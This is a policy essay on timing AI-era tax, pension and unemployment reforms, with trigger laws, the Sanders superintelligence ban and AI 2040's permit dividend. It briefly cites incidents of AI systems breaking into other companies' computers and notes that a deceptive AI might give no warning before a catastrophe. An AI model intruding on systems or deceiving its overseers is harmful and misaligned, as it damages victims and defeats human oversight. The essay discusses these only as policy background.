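The calculation is different for people who want to use their savings to help others. World wealth is about $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. If the owner kept that share through the transition and then used it ten times as well as the average owner, it would be like directing 20 billionths of the world's wealth. If another $10 billion of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, giving the $1 million to safety today would cut the risk by one in a million, which is worth about fifty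 times as much. But the one percentage point is a guess. If the true figure is a hundredth of that, the donor would do about twice as much good by saving the money.

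## Whether tax and pension reform can wait

One argument for putting catastrophe prevention first is that tax and pension reform can wait until advanced AI exists and humans have kept control of it. By then the country would be much richer. Legislators would know which jobs had disappeared and who owned the machines, and they could ask AI for advice.

### The advantages of waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared planners to nearsighted people, because the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, only to find that a different kind mattered or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research on a distant risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done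 later.

Tax law has the same problem. A token tax written this year might be useless by 2036 if AI companies no longer charged by the token. Even Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable models, says in a policy paper that it cannot confidently forecast AI capabilities a few years ahead. Its economic proposals are for AI that exists now or will arrive within about a year, and are meant to "buy time".

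But Ord also argued that some work is worth more when done early. This includes checking whether current efforts are heading in the right direction, and building skills, money and influence that will be useful whatever happens. In public finance, it might mean learning to measure economic rent or setting up a payment system that reaches every adult, neither of which requires guessing which tax will work best.

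Ord was writing when experts expected human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which left decades for the specific work. If AI starts improving itself within a year or two, as some researchers at AI companies think possible, there may be no good time to do that work later. Ord has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody can predict the date precisely and that people should plan for that uncertainty.

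A simple calculation shows how much better a later reform would have to be. Suppose transformative AI has a probability h of arriving in any given year, and a reform is worthless unless it is in place by then. Waiting n years is worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of the reform by at least

1 / (1 − h)^n

A five-year wait is worthwhile only if it makes the reform 29 percent better when h is 5 percent, or three times as good when h is 20 percent. The formula overstates the case against waiting in one respect, because a late reform usually does some good. It also assumes that AI arrives without warning. A government that could count on three years' warning could safely put off any two-year reform until the warning came.

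Some reforms would be worth making even if the extreme AI scenarios never happened. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation recommends sticking to these. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* cites Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, who expect a tax on AI alone to achieve far less than its supporters hope. They would rather revise how the United States taxes capital in general. A broad reform of this kind is less likely to be designed for a future that doesn't happen, since it doesn't depend on which companies or products do well.

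### What could be left to AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets out the argument for deferral before criticising it. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and tax policy won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to design the tax system. On this argument, only alignment needs work today.

They accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery enormously, for example, there is little point in hiring more people to look for drugs by hand. But other problems will arrive before any AI can solve them. Pensions and unemployment benefits are probably among these, because replacing an insurance clerk takes a much less capable AI than redesigning social insurance and persuading a legislature to agree.

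Negotiating new institutions and treaties can also take years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would always speed this up much. The worldwide capital tax that Trammell and Patel discuss would need a treaty. An AI could draft the treaty quickly, but governments would still have to trust one another enough to sign it.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share power if they win that race, since a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is better than a 20 percent chance of having everything. The winner would have no reason to make that promise afterwards.

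The same logic applies to taxing AI companies. Suppose one of five companies will end up with a fortune of 100, and each is equally likely to be the winner. If legislators pass a law now that will take half of the winner's fortune, it costs each company 10 on average. If they wait until the winner is known, the law costs that company 50, and the company has 100 to spend on fighting it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of problems that need early work includes the concentration of power but not taxes or pensions. By their tests, a government could leave retirement ages and most tax rates until later, but it would have more reason to start early on capital ownership and tax treaties.

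Even a government that decides to wait for AI advice has to prepare for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. They recommend changing the rules that restrict this use and collecting good data so that AI can help sooner. For taxes, useful data would include who ultimately owns each company, which many tax authorities don't know.

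### Whether governments could still tax later

The main argument against waiting is that governments may lose the power to act. *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, a Noema essay by Huang and Manning, warns that by the time redistribution is necessary, the people who control AI may be able to evade tax and other citizens may be too weak to demand a share. Huang and Manning therefore prefer "predistribution", giving people income-earning resources before inequality grows. A basic income could serve this purpose if it came early enough for people to invest the money, but they fear that it might lack political support until the labour market collapses.

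One of their historical examples is less gloomy than they suggest. They say America's robber barons reshaped the rules in their own favour, but the country adopted a constitutional amendment in 1913 that allowed a federal income tax, and by 1918 the top rate was 77 percent. Very rich people therefore can't always prevent heavy taxation. But the government still depended on millions of workers and soldiers then, and full automation would end that dependence.

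Their best example is probably the GI Bill, which gave American veterans access to education, housing and business loans. Congress passed it in June 1944, more than a year before the war ended, so the programme existed when most veterans came home. However, education might be a poor thing to distribute before full automation, because skills would then lose much of their value, and shares and land would be safer.

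The better reason to buy shares early is political, because citizens who already own shares will resist losing them. Buying early may not save money, since investors may already have bid up the price.

A tax law offers less protection, because anyone powerful enough to block a tax in ten years may also be powerful enough to repeal one. In 2010 Congress passed a 40 percent tax on expensive employer health plans, due to start in 2018. Later Congresses postponed it twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Passing a law early still has some value, because opponents need a vote in both houses to repeal it but need only one house to block it.

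### How long past reforms took

Major reforms have often taken decades:

- **US Social Security:** A commission reported in January 1983, when the system was months from running short of money, and President Reagan signed the resulting law in April. It raised the age for a full pension from 65 to 67, but so gradually that the first people with a pension age of 67 will reach it in 2027, 44 years later.
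- **Australia's consumption tax:** A government review recommended a broad consumption tax in 1975. The treasurer tried and failed to introduce one in 1985, and the opposition lost an election while campaigning for one in 1993. The tax finally began in July 2000.
- **Norway's oil fund:** Norway found its first large oil field in 1969. A government committee proposed a fund in 1983, parliament created it in 1990, and the first money went in six years after that.

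These delays have different causes, and AI would shorten some more than others. In Australia the delay was mostly political. Once the government published its final plan in August 1998, it needed less than two years to pass the law and start collecting the tax. Congress chose to raise the American pension age slowly, to give people time to adjust their plans. It acted quickly when it had to find money, and the same law raised payroll taxes from January 1984.

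Paying people is faster still. In March 2020 Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult to help people through the Covid-19 pandemic, and the first arrived within three weeks. The government could borrow the money because lenders expected it to keep collecting taxes. A country could therefore leave much of its emergency support until people needed it, as long as lenders believed it would eventually be able to tax AI. But it could not build up a large public fund or forty years of workers' pension savings that quickly.

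### Laws that respond to job losses

One compromise is to pass a law now that takes effect, or becomes stronger, only if AI causes mass unemployment. Legislators can then prepare without asking voters to pay now for measures that may never be needed.

The best-known recent bill would tie its tax only partly to unemployment. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the proposal, which Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced in August. A large AI company would pay 2 percent of the value of its tokens or 3 percent of its AI revenue, whichever was more. The tax would start even if AI destroyed no jobs, because these rates would apply while unemployment was 5 percent or less. They would rise if unemployment went higher.

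In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said the second measure was meant to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, companies would usually owe the revenue-based amount, because the token-based amount is higher only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue. That might happen at a company that gives away much of its service.

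All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, this agency would give grants to states, colleges, nonprofits and others to create full-time jobs in areas like child care and housing, and could spend up to a fifth of the money on training. Social Security would gain only from the payroll taxes on those jobs.

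The starting rates would not pay for many jobs. If the tax covered AI sales of $200 billion, 3 percent would raise $6 billion, enough for 75,000 jobs at $80,000 each, while one percent of the American labour force is about 1.7 million people. But revenue would grow with AI sales as well as with unemployment. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), the computer scientist Serena Booth calls this an advantage, because the tax would raise little if predictions of mass job losses turned out to be wrong. Whether a token tax could keep raising money in the long run is a separate problem.

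Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes a true trigger. It would start a tax on the value of all companies, payable in shares or cash, when an index of job disruption became high enough. The index is

(100 − E) + (U6 − U3) + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × E / 100

E is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. U3 is the official unemployment rate. U6 also counts part-time workers who want full-time jobs and some people who have stopped looking for work, so the difference between the two rates roughly measures underemployment. The last part measures how far wages are falling behind prices.

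Mills puts the index at 22 in normal times and estimates that it peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. The tax would start once the index had stayed above 37 for six months. Each point above 22 would add 0.01 percentage points to the quarterly rate, up to a limit of 0.49 percent. At 37 the rate would be 0.15 percent, which would raise $144 billion a quarter if American companies were worth $96 trillion, as Mills assumes for 2032. Adults would receive 60 percent of the money, the federal government 30 percent, and a permanent fund 10 percent.

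In Mills's extreme scenario, 70 percent of working-age adults have no job in 2050. Each adult then receives $13,630 a year and the government receives $1.9 trillion, less than half of what federal income and payroll taxes raise today. Mills assumes that company values grow by 7 percent a year. If 2 points of that are inflation, $13,630 in 2050 would be worth about $8,300 in today's money. The plan would prevent some destitution but leave a large budget shortfall.

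Insurance for displaced workers would be a more modest step. The economist Robert Litan presents it in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* as a way to protect workers from disruption at a reasonable cost. One established form is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. A US programme for older workers who lost their jobs to imports paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000.

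If a similar scheme covered workers of all ages, and a million people a year moved from jobs paying $60,000 to jobs paying $50,000, each would receive $5,000 a year for two years. Two million people would be claiming at any time, at a cost of $10 billion a year, or about 0.03 percent of GDP. However, wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find another job, so it would be cheapest just when AI was doing the most damage. *Resilient by Design* therefore adds a second tier, an income guarantee for a future in which joblessness is widespread and lasting.

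Setting up a scheme early doesn't ensure that it works. The United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to prepare for job losses from trade, but the programme failed to reach many of the workers who needed it, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). No workers qualified until 1969, largely because they had to show that they had lost their jobs because of tariff cuts. People would find it at least as hard to prove that AI had taken their jobs, so benefits should depend on losing a job, whatever the reason.

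### Whether a trigger would work in time

Other American proposals tie benefits or emergency action to the unemployment rate. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes a bill from Senator Ron Wyden under which unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*, reports that Senator Brian Schatz has drafted a bill to start an automatic government response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters. A 2025 Senate bill, the *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025*, uses a rise in unemployment instead of a fixed level, and requires the three-month average to be at least half a percentage point above an earlier low.

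The choice of trigger greatly affects the timing. Suppose unemployment starts at 4.5 percent and rises by one percentage point a month, more than four times as fast as it did after 2007. Suppose also that the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work falls from 80 percent at the same pace, while underemployment and wage growth stay normal.

| Proposal | Trigger | Months until the economy meets it | Unemployment by then |
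| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act | Three-month average up half a point | 2 | 6.5% |
| Wyden's bill | Unemployment of 8.5% | 4 | 8.5% |
| Schatz's draft | Above 5.5% for two quarters | 6 | 10.5% |
| Mills's tax | Index above 37 for six months | 21 | 25.5% |

Official figures come out weeks after the month they describe, so each measure would start a little later than this. Mills's tax would start sooner if underemployment also rose, but still long after families and the Treasury had begun to run short of money. The tax would start this late because Mills chose a high threshold to keep ordinary recessions from triggering it.

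The index also works poorly when pay falls but people keep their jobs, because it measures how fast wages are changing, not how low they are. If real wages fell by 30 percent in one year and then stayed at that level, the index would return to normal the next year, and the tax would stop even though workers were still much poorer.

A small rise in unemployment seems a good enough trigger for unemployment benefits. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If AI follows this pattern, unemployment will rise sharply enough for the trigger to work, and the government can borrow to cover a delay of a few months.

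A fast takeoff is a harder case because it could be over before unemployment changed much. An AI company could automate its own research in six months while most offices carried on as before and unemployment stayed below 5 percent. None of the four triggers would have worked by then, yet the company might already have far more power than any legislature had planned for. A delay that is tolerable for unemployment benefits could be disastrous for a law meant to stop a few owners from becoming too powerful to tax.

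Such a law would need an earlier signal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a marker for the start of very rapid AI progress, such as the automation of half the work of machine-learning researchers. They want it mainly to alert decision-makers, but a government could also use it to start buying shares or to bring in a higher tax on large fortunes. But AI companies hold the information, and they would have a reason to understate how much of the work is automated if reaching 50 percent raised their taxes, so outside inspectors would have to measure it.

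Another option is to give the public ownership without waiting for a trigger. Osmonbekov reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. The public would already own part of them, so it would not matter whether unemployment rose in time to set off a trigger. But the bill covers only three companies that are prominent in 2026, and others may end up with most of the profits.

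## Whether the two causes compete for attention or help each other

Working on AI taxes might leave Congress less time for AI safety, or it might lead members to care more about both. Most of the evidence is about the public rather than Congress, and it comes from research on the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing.

### What extinction stories do to other worries

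*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

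Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings for present harms did not fall, and rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the latter could easily be chance. People who had just read about extinction still put bias, misinformation and job losses among the most pressing risks.

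In one contrary result from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The third experiment instead found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.4 but compatible with a fall of 0.1. Extinction stories might therefore distract people slightly, at least briefly, but the experiments cannot show the effect of years of such stories.

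People who put catastrophe first have the reverse fear, that arguments about jobs and taxes will draw attention away from the warning that AI may be deadly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives campaigners a reason to talk about jobs anyway. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when a message is about something close to home, such as employment or mental health. They say that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. But someone who starts to worry about AI because of a threatened job may want retraining and have no opinion on whether companies should test their models for dangerous abilities.

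*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concedes that one worry sometimes crowds out another, but advises readers to presume that claims of distraction are false. That presumption seems to fit the evidence on public opinion, but it is less safe for institutions.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A survey participant can give both dangers a higher score, but a committee that holds ten hearings a year on AI cannot devote six to jobs and six to catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's results, which do not show what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented present harms less visible. The Oxford economist Carvalho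 (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly complains that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed political and economic risks.

Whether the two causes compete for attention depends largely on whether total attention is fixed. Suppose a congressional committee holds ten hearings on AI, six of them about catastrophe. If job losses then make AI a leading political issue, the committee might hold thirty, ten of them about catastrophe. Catastrophe's share would fall from 60 percent to 33, but legislators would hear more about it than before. A foundation with a fixed budget can't expand its spending in this way, and the few congressional aides who understand AI well enough to draft a bill have limited time.

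Counts of hearings, staff hours and grants from before and after job losses became a prominent issue would be better evidence than any survey. Without those counts, the best guide is how politicians and campaigners have behaved.

### Anger about jobs as a route to safety rules

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, want a lasting international ban on the most advanced AI research, and think that workers could win it. They offer this as an alternative to a proposal by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne to allow AI accidents to happen and use them to build support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a useful accident would have to be alarming without being disastrous, and that a deceptive AI might give no warning at all. Companies can also dismiss an accident as a fault that engineers will fix, but mass unemployment is harder to dismiss. Unions are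 better placed than small AI safety organisations to act in many countries at once, and owners of small businesses might join them. Workers would support the ban to defend their jobs, and protection from extinction would be a side effect.

On transition policy, Sterri and Skjelbred come close to arguing against combining the two causes. They think sudden job losses unite workers, whereas gradual ones let governments placate people with small concessions and lead workers to blame themselves for not learning new skills. In the short run, their strategy might therefore mean speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften it. Their examples are labour protections, taxes on the use of AI and universal basic income.

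A generous safety net could reduce support for AI safety laws. Suppose 20 percent of legislators would vote for a strict safety law because they fear catastrophe, and another 35 percent because their constituents are losing jobs. The law would pass with 55 percent. If a generous basic income satisfied enough of the second group to shrink it to 25 percent, the law would fail with 45 percent. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* makes a milder version of this point, that temporary income support may dampen a political backlash against AI.

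Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious, but they defend it by pointing out that employers are generally allowed to replace workers with machines, because automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run. That argument supports automation, but it does not justify withholding help from people who have lost their jobs so that they stay angry. The strategy would also be hard to carry out openly. Some people in AI safety would have to hasten job losses while others organised the victims, who would hardly trust their allies if they found out.

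They also list ways mass unemployment could make a catastrophe more likely. Skilled people without work might use AI to do harm, an authoritarian government might come to power and refuse to cooperate with other countries, or international tensions might lead to war. These dangers are serious enough that a safety net could easily reduce the total risk even if it made a ban less likely. Benefits might also do little to calm people, since displaced workers move towards populism even in countries that compensate them.

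AI could become dangerous inside a company long before most workers noticed any change. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that widespread automation should come first, because investors will stop paying for bigger models unless earlier ones earn money. But in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, *AI 2040*'s main author, Daniel Kokotajlo, says AI companies are starting by automating their own jobs, and that it would be much better if they automated other people's jobs first and their own last.

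An alliance with workers need not depend on their suffering. A safety group could help a union win better unemployment insurance and ask the union to support model testing in return. But the union's members might lose interest if they get what they want from a policy that does nothing for safety, such as wage insurance or a share of AI profits. They might also want things that hinder safety work. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a ban led by workers could stigmatise alignment research, because people might see the research as a step towards systems that would replace workers.

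### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders has used both kinds of argument. In his Fox News article *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he tells readers that there is a good chance AI will take their jobs. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres, which his office described as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the moratorium would last until Congress passed a law against AI products that threaten, among other things, the well-being of working families and the future of humanity.

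The boldest of these bills followed in September. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who had introduced a token tax the month before, proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would:

- forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI, permanently
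- pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules and could review models
- make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, backed by measures such as export controls
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, bases its case for the bill on control, citing recent incidents in which AI systems broke into other companies' computers. But the ban would also protect jobs. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would count a system as superintelligent if it could match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if people could easily modify it to do so. This definition is much broader than the usual one, and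 a system able to do most office jobs would probably meet it. If the ban held, governments could keep relying on wages for much longer. The broad definition could also cause trouble, since some models already on sale come close to meeting it.

A second part of the definition covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who care mainly about catastrophe would want that part, and some of them supported the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and from a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The same month, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

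The bills Sanders and Casar have announced show that the two causes can share sponsors, and perhaps also the support of AI companies' opponents in both parties. The bills are weaker evidence that the causes don't compete for Congress's time, because announcing a bill takes little of that time and Congress has passed none of them. The causes would start to compete once a majority wanted to pass something and had to choose what.

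### AI in the 2026 election campaign

In September 2026 no such majority existed. Fortune reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress whose members had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules.

Politicians outside Congress were moving faster. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates hurried to publish proposals on AI before the November midterms. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate it, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies. A poll also found that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment, though not necessarily about catastrophe.

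One would expect this if everyday complaints about AI helped the cause of safety. But the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for more government oversight at the same time, and AI systems had recently broken into other companies' computers, so the politicians may have been responding to the danger itself. How the Congress that meets in January 2027 uses its time will be a better test. Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar will have to introduce theirs again. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, would have to sign anything that passed.

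### Permits that pay a dividend

If legislative time is the scarce resource, a single law that served both aims would be valuable. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of July 2026, contains the most detailed proposal of this kind. In the scenario, the United States, China and eventually other countries agree to limit how fast their stocks of AI chips and robots grow. Companies in each country buy tradable permits for the chips and robots they want to add, much like European permits to emit carbon dioxide. The government pays the proceeds to its citizens.

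Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build and will earn its owner $250,000 over its life. Companies would normally keep building robots until competition brought those earnings down towards $50,000. If the government limits the number of robots, the earnings stay high, and companies will bid up to $200,000 for a permit to build one. The permit price is an economic rent created by the limit, and the government can collect it without discouraging anyone from building a robot that the limit allows. The economic loss comes from the limit itself, which prevents companies from building other robots that people would have found useful.

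In the scenario, the stock can grow no more than fourfold a year. By 2032 the United States is limited to 80 million robots and 5 billion chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review. A robot permit costs around $200,000. If companies bought all 80 million at that price in one year, the government would receive $16 trillion, or about $46,000 for each of 350 million Americans. This is close to the review's figure of $45,000 for the 2032 dividend, but the match may be a coincidence, since chip permits would also raise money and the government would have other expenses.

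Accounts of the dividend vary. In *Introducing Plan A* it starts a year later, at $25,000. *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the scenario's creators, mentions $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040. All these figures depend on extraordinary growth. The review reports that US output grows by a bit over 80 percent a year from 2033 to 2039, which would multiply it about 60-fold. The reviewer expects growth closer to 30 to 60 percent a year. At 30 percent, output would grow only sixfold over those seven years.

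The scheme helps safety in several ways. Both countries need to know where the chips are to check that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, and the government can use the same records to work out who owes money for permits. The equipment for checking would be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that later costs would be 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. The limits also stop one country from outgrowing the other. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold within ten years, and China would have little reason to stay in the agreement.

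The dividend, in turn, helps keep voters supporting the slowdown. Zvi explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan's creators rejected a complete halt because they thought it would not last. They expect an agreement to survive only if people see continued progress and receive some of the benefits. This is probably the best argument that the two causes can help each other, since an international agreement might have to survive several American elections.

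Reactions to the scenario are also somewhat reassuring for people who fear that talk of money will drown out warnings of danger. Zvi lists the five points that readers were most likely to take from it: slowing AI down, making a deal with China, monitoring computing power, threatening to destroy each other's data centres if the deal collapses, and everything still moving very fast. The dividend isn't among them, even though it could be worth more than a million dollars a year to every American.

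### Objections to the permits

The most worrying objection is that the source of the dividend could also make a catastrophe worse. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, points out that the agreement would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but let computing power keep growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times as fast. If the agreement broke down in 2033, the burst would be 25 times (5²) as fast as it would have been without the agreement. In 2040 it would be about 600 times (5⁴) as fast, so progress that would have taken a year could take a day.

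Kokotajlo answers that each side should be able to destroy the data centres the other has built since the agreement began, which would return them roughly to where they started. This requires governments to destroy the source of their citizens' income during a crisis. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that speed may not be the main danger, because researchers would know much more about alignment by then. In *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, the AI Futures Project is open to a version that relies more on limiting computing power. That would leave less computing power that could worsen a crisis, but also fewer permits to sell.

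Robots are also hard to measure. A government can compare chips by operations per second, but the AI Futures Project admits that robots have no natural equivalent. If every robot needed a permit at the same price, companies would build fewer, larger robots. The project also calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and says that none of its members are economists.

The permit price is also sensitive to earnings. If the robot in the example above earned its owner $100,000 instead of $250,000, companies would pay at most $50,000 for a permit, so a 60 percent drop in earnings would cut the government's revenue from each permit by 75 percent. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth would reach 50 percent in 2032, especially if the public's entire gain came from permits. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes this criticism and replies that Krier ignores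 the detailed case for explosive growth. Zvi thinks the projections are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. The planned slowdown would survive it, but a dividend worth $1 million hardly would.

Krier also objects to letting officials control how much computing power exists and collect money from the shortage they create. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that a US president can already take over an AI company or block its sales, and that their plan would spread power by making all AI research public. This answers the objection about control better than the one about money, because a government that profits from a shortage may keep it going after the danger has passed.

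Politics could stop the plan before it took effect. In the plan, an alarmed president acts quickly, but Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress controls spending, private companies own the data centres, and a treaty needs the Senate's consent. The plan's creators put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks the chance of a total catastrophe would be about 15 percent even if it did.

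The robot limit might be the hardest part to agree on. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that China would object to a limit based on population, because it already has more robots than the United States, and the United States would object to one based on how many robots each country has at the time. Within the United States, Democrats might demand strict limits to save jobs, and Republicans loose ones to create wealth. The reviewer therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two, while the danger of rapidly rebuilding chip factories is still small. If the reviewer is right, pursuing both aims in one treaty could delay the part that prevents a catastrophe.

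### What the AI companies propose

Two leading AI companies have also published economic plans. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, suggests a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to finance (The Next Web, 2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. The paper also raises the idea of taxing automated labour, and of relying less on payroll taxes and more on taxes on capital gains and company profits.

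Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, covers catastrophic and economic risks together in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He favours progressive taxation, either in general or aimed at AI companies, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a badly designed one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also presents one framework for the safety of advanced AI and another for the economy, as "two sides of the same challenge".

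According to Windfall Trust, Anthropic's economic framework has three stages. While unemployment is around 5 percent, the government would give people investment accounts that include shares in AI companies, and insure them against falls in pay. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits. If unemployment rose above its historical peak, it would move towards a basic income, financed by taxes on consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

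Anthropic would also support slowing AI development if workers lost their jobs faster than the economy could adjust, as long as the same rules applied to every company. Job losses would then be a reason for a slowdown that people worried about catastrophe might want anyway. The programmer Vitalik Buterin, whom Zvi quotes, similarly suggests that people who disagree about the danger could agree now on a set of alarming events, perhaps including unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them all more willing to slow down. Sceptics could accept because they don't expect these events to happen. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement.

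It is unclear how much the companies would give up under any of these plans. As a test, Windfall Trust suggests that Anthropic give the public some of its shares if it holds an IPO. Anthropic has not promised to do so.

### Whether a government would slow down its own source of income

Public ownership of AI companies gives voters a reason to want those companies to succeed. Windfall Trust makes this point about Anthropic's investment accounts, which would let the typical voter benefit from AI "as a stakeholder". That could make people more willing to accept AI and less willing to restrict it. Amodei argues that data centres already account for so much of US growth that they tie the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones and encourage it to oppose regulation.

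The history of tobacco regulation suggests that depending on an industry for money makes governments reluctant to ruin it, but not necessarily to restrict it. In 1998 the largest American cigarette companies agreed to make yearly payments to the states to settle lawsuits over the cost of treating smokers. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal in another case. Dozens of state attorneys general asked for a smaller bond because they feared that the company would go bankrupt and stop paying the states. Many states still raised cigarette taxes in the same years, which both brought in money and reduced smoking.

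Sanders's proposals would put the two causes in conflict. In June he called for a public fund that would own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and in September for a ban on the technology these companies hope to build. If the three companies were worth $3 trillion and the ban cut their value by 40 percent, the fund would lose $600 billion, or about $1,800 per American. Voters might accept that loss to avoid a catastrophe, but they would be harder to persuade than if they had no stake in the companies.

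A pension fund could reduce the conflict by holding shares in the whole economy. If AI companies made up 10 percent of its investments, the same ban would cost it 4 percent of its value, and some of its other companies might gain. But this would make the fund worse insurance against lost wages. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to own assets that do well when AI destroys wages, which are likely to lose the most from a ban. A fund that protects workers well against automation therefore has more reason to oppose slowing it.

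Permits create a different incentive, because a government can earn more by selling fewer. If it issues 10 percent fewer permits and the price rises by 20 percent, revenue goes up by 8 percent. If the price rises by only 5 percent, revenue falls by 5.5 percent. So a treasury that depends on permits might welcome a slowdown if companies want chips and robots enough to pay much more for them. A treasury that taxes AI companies' profits would more often lose revenue from one.

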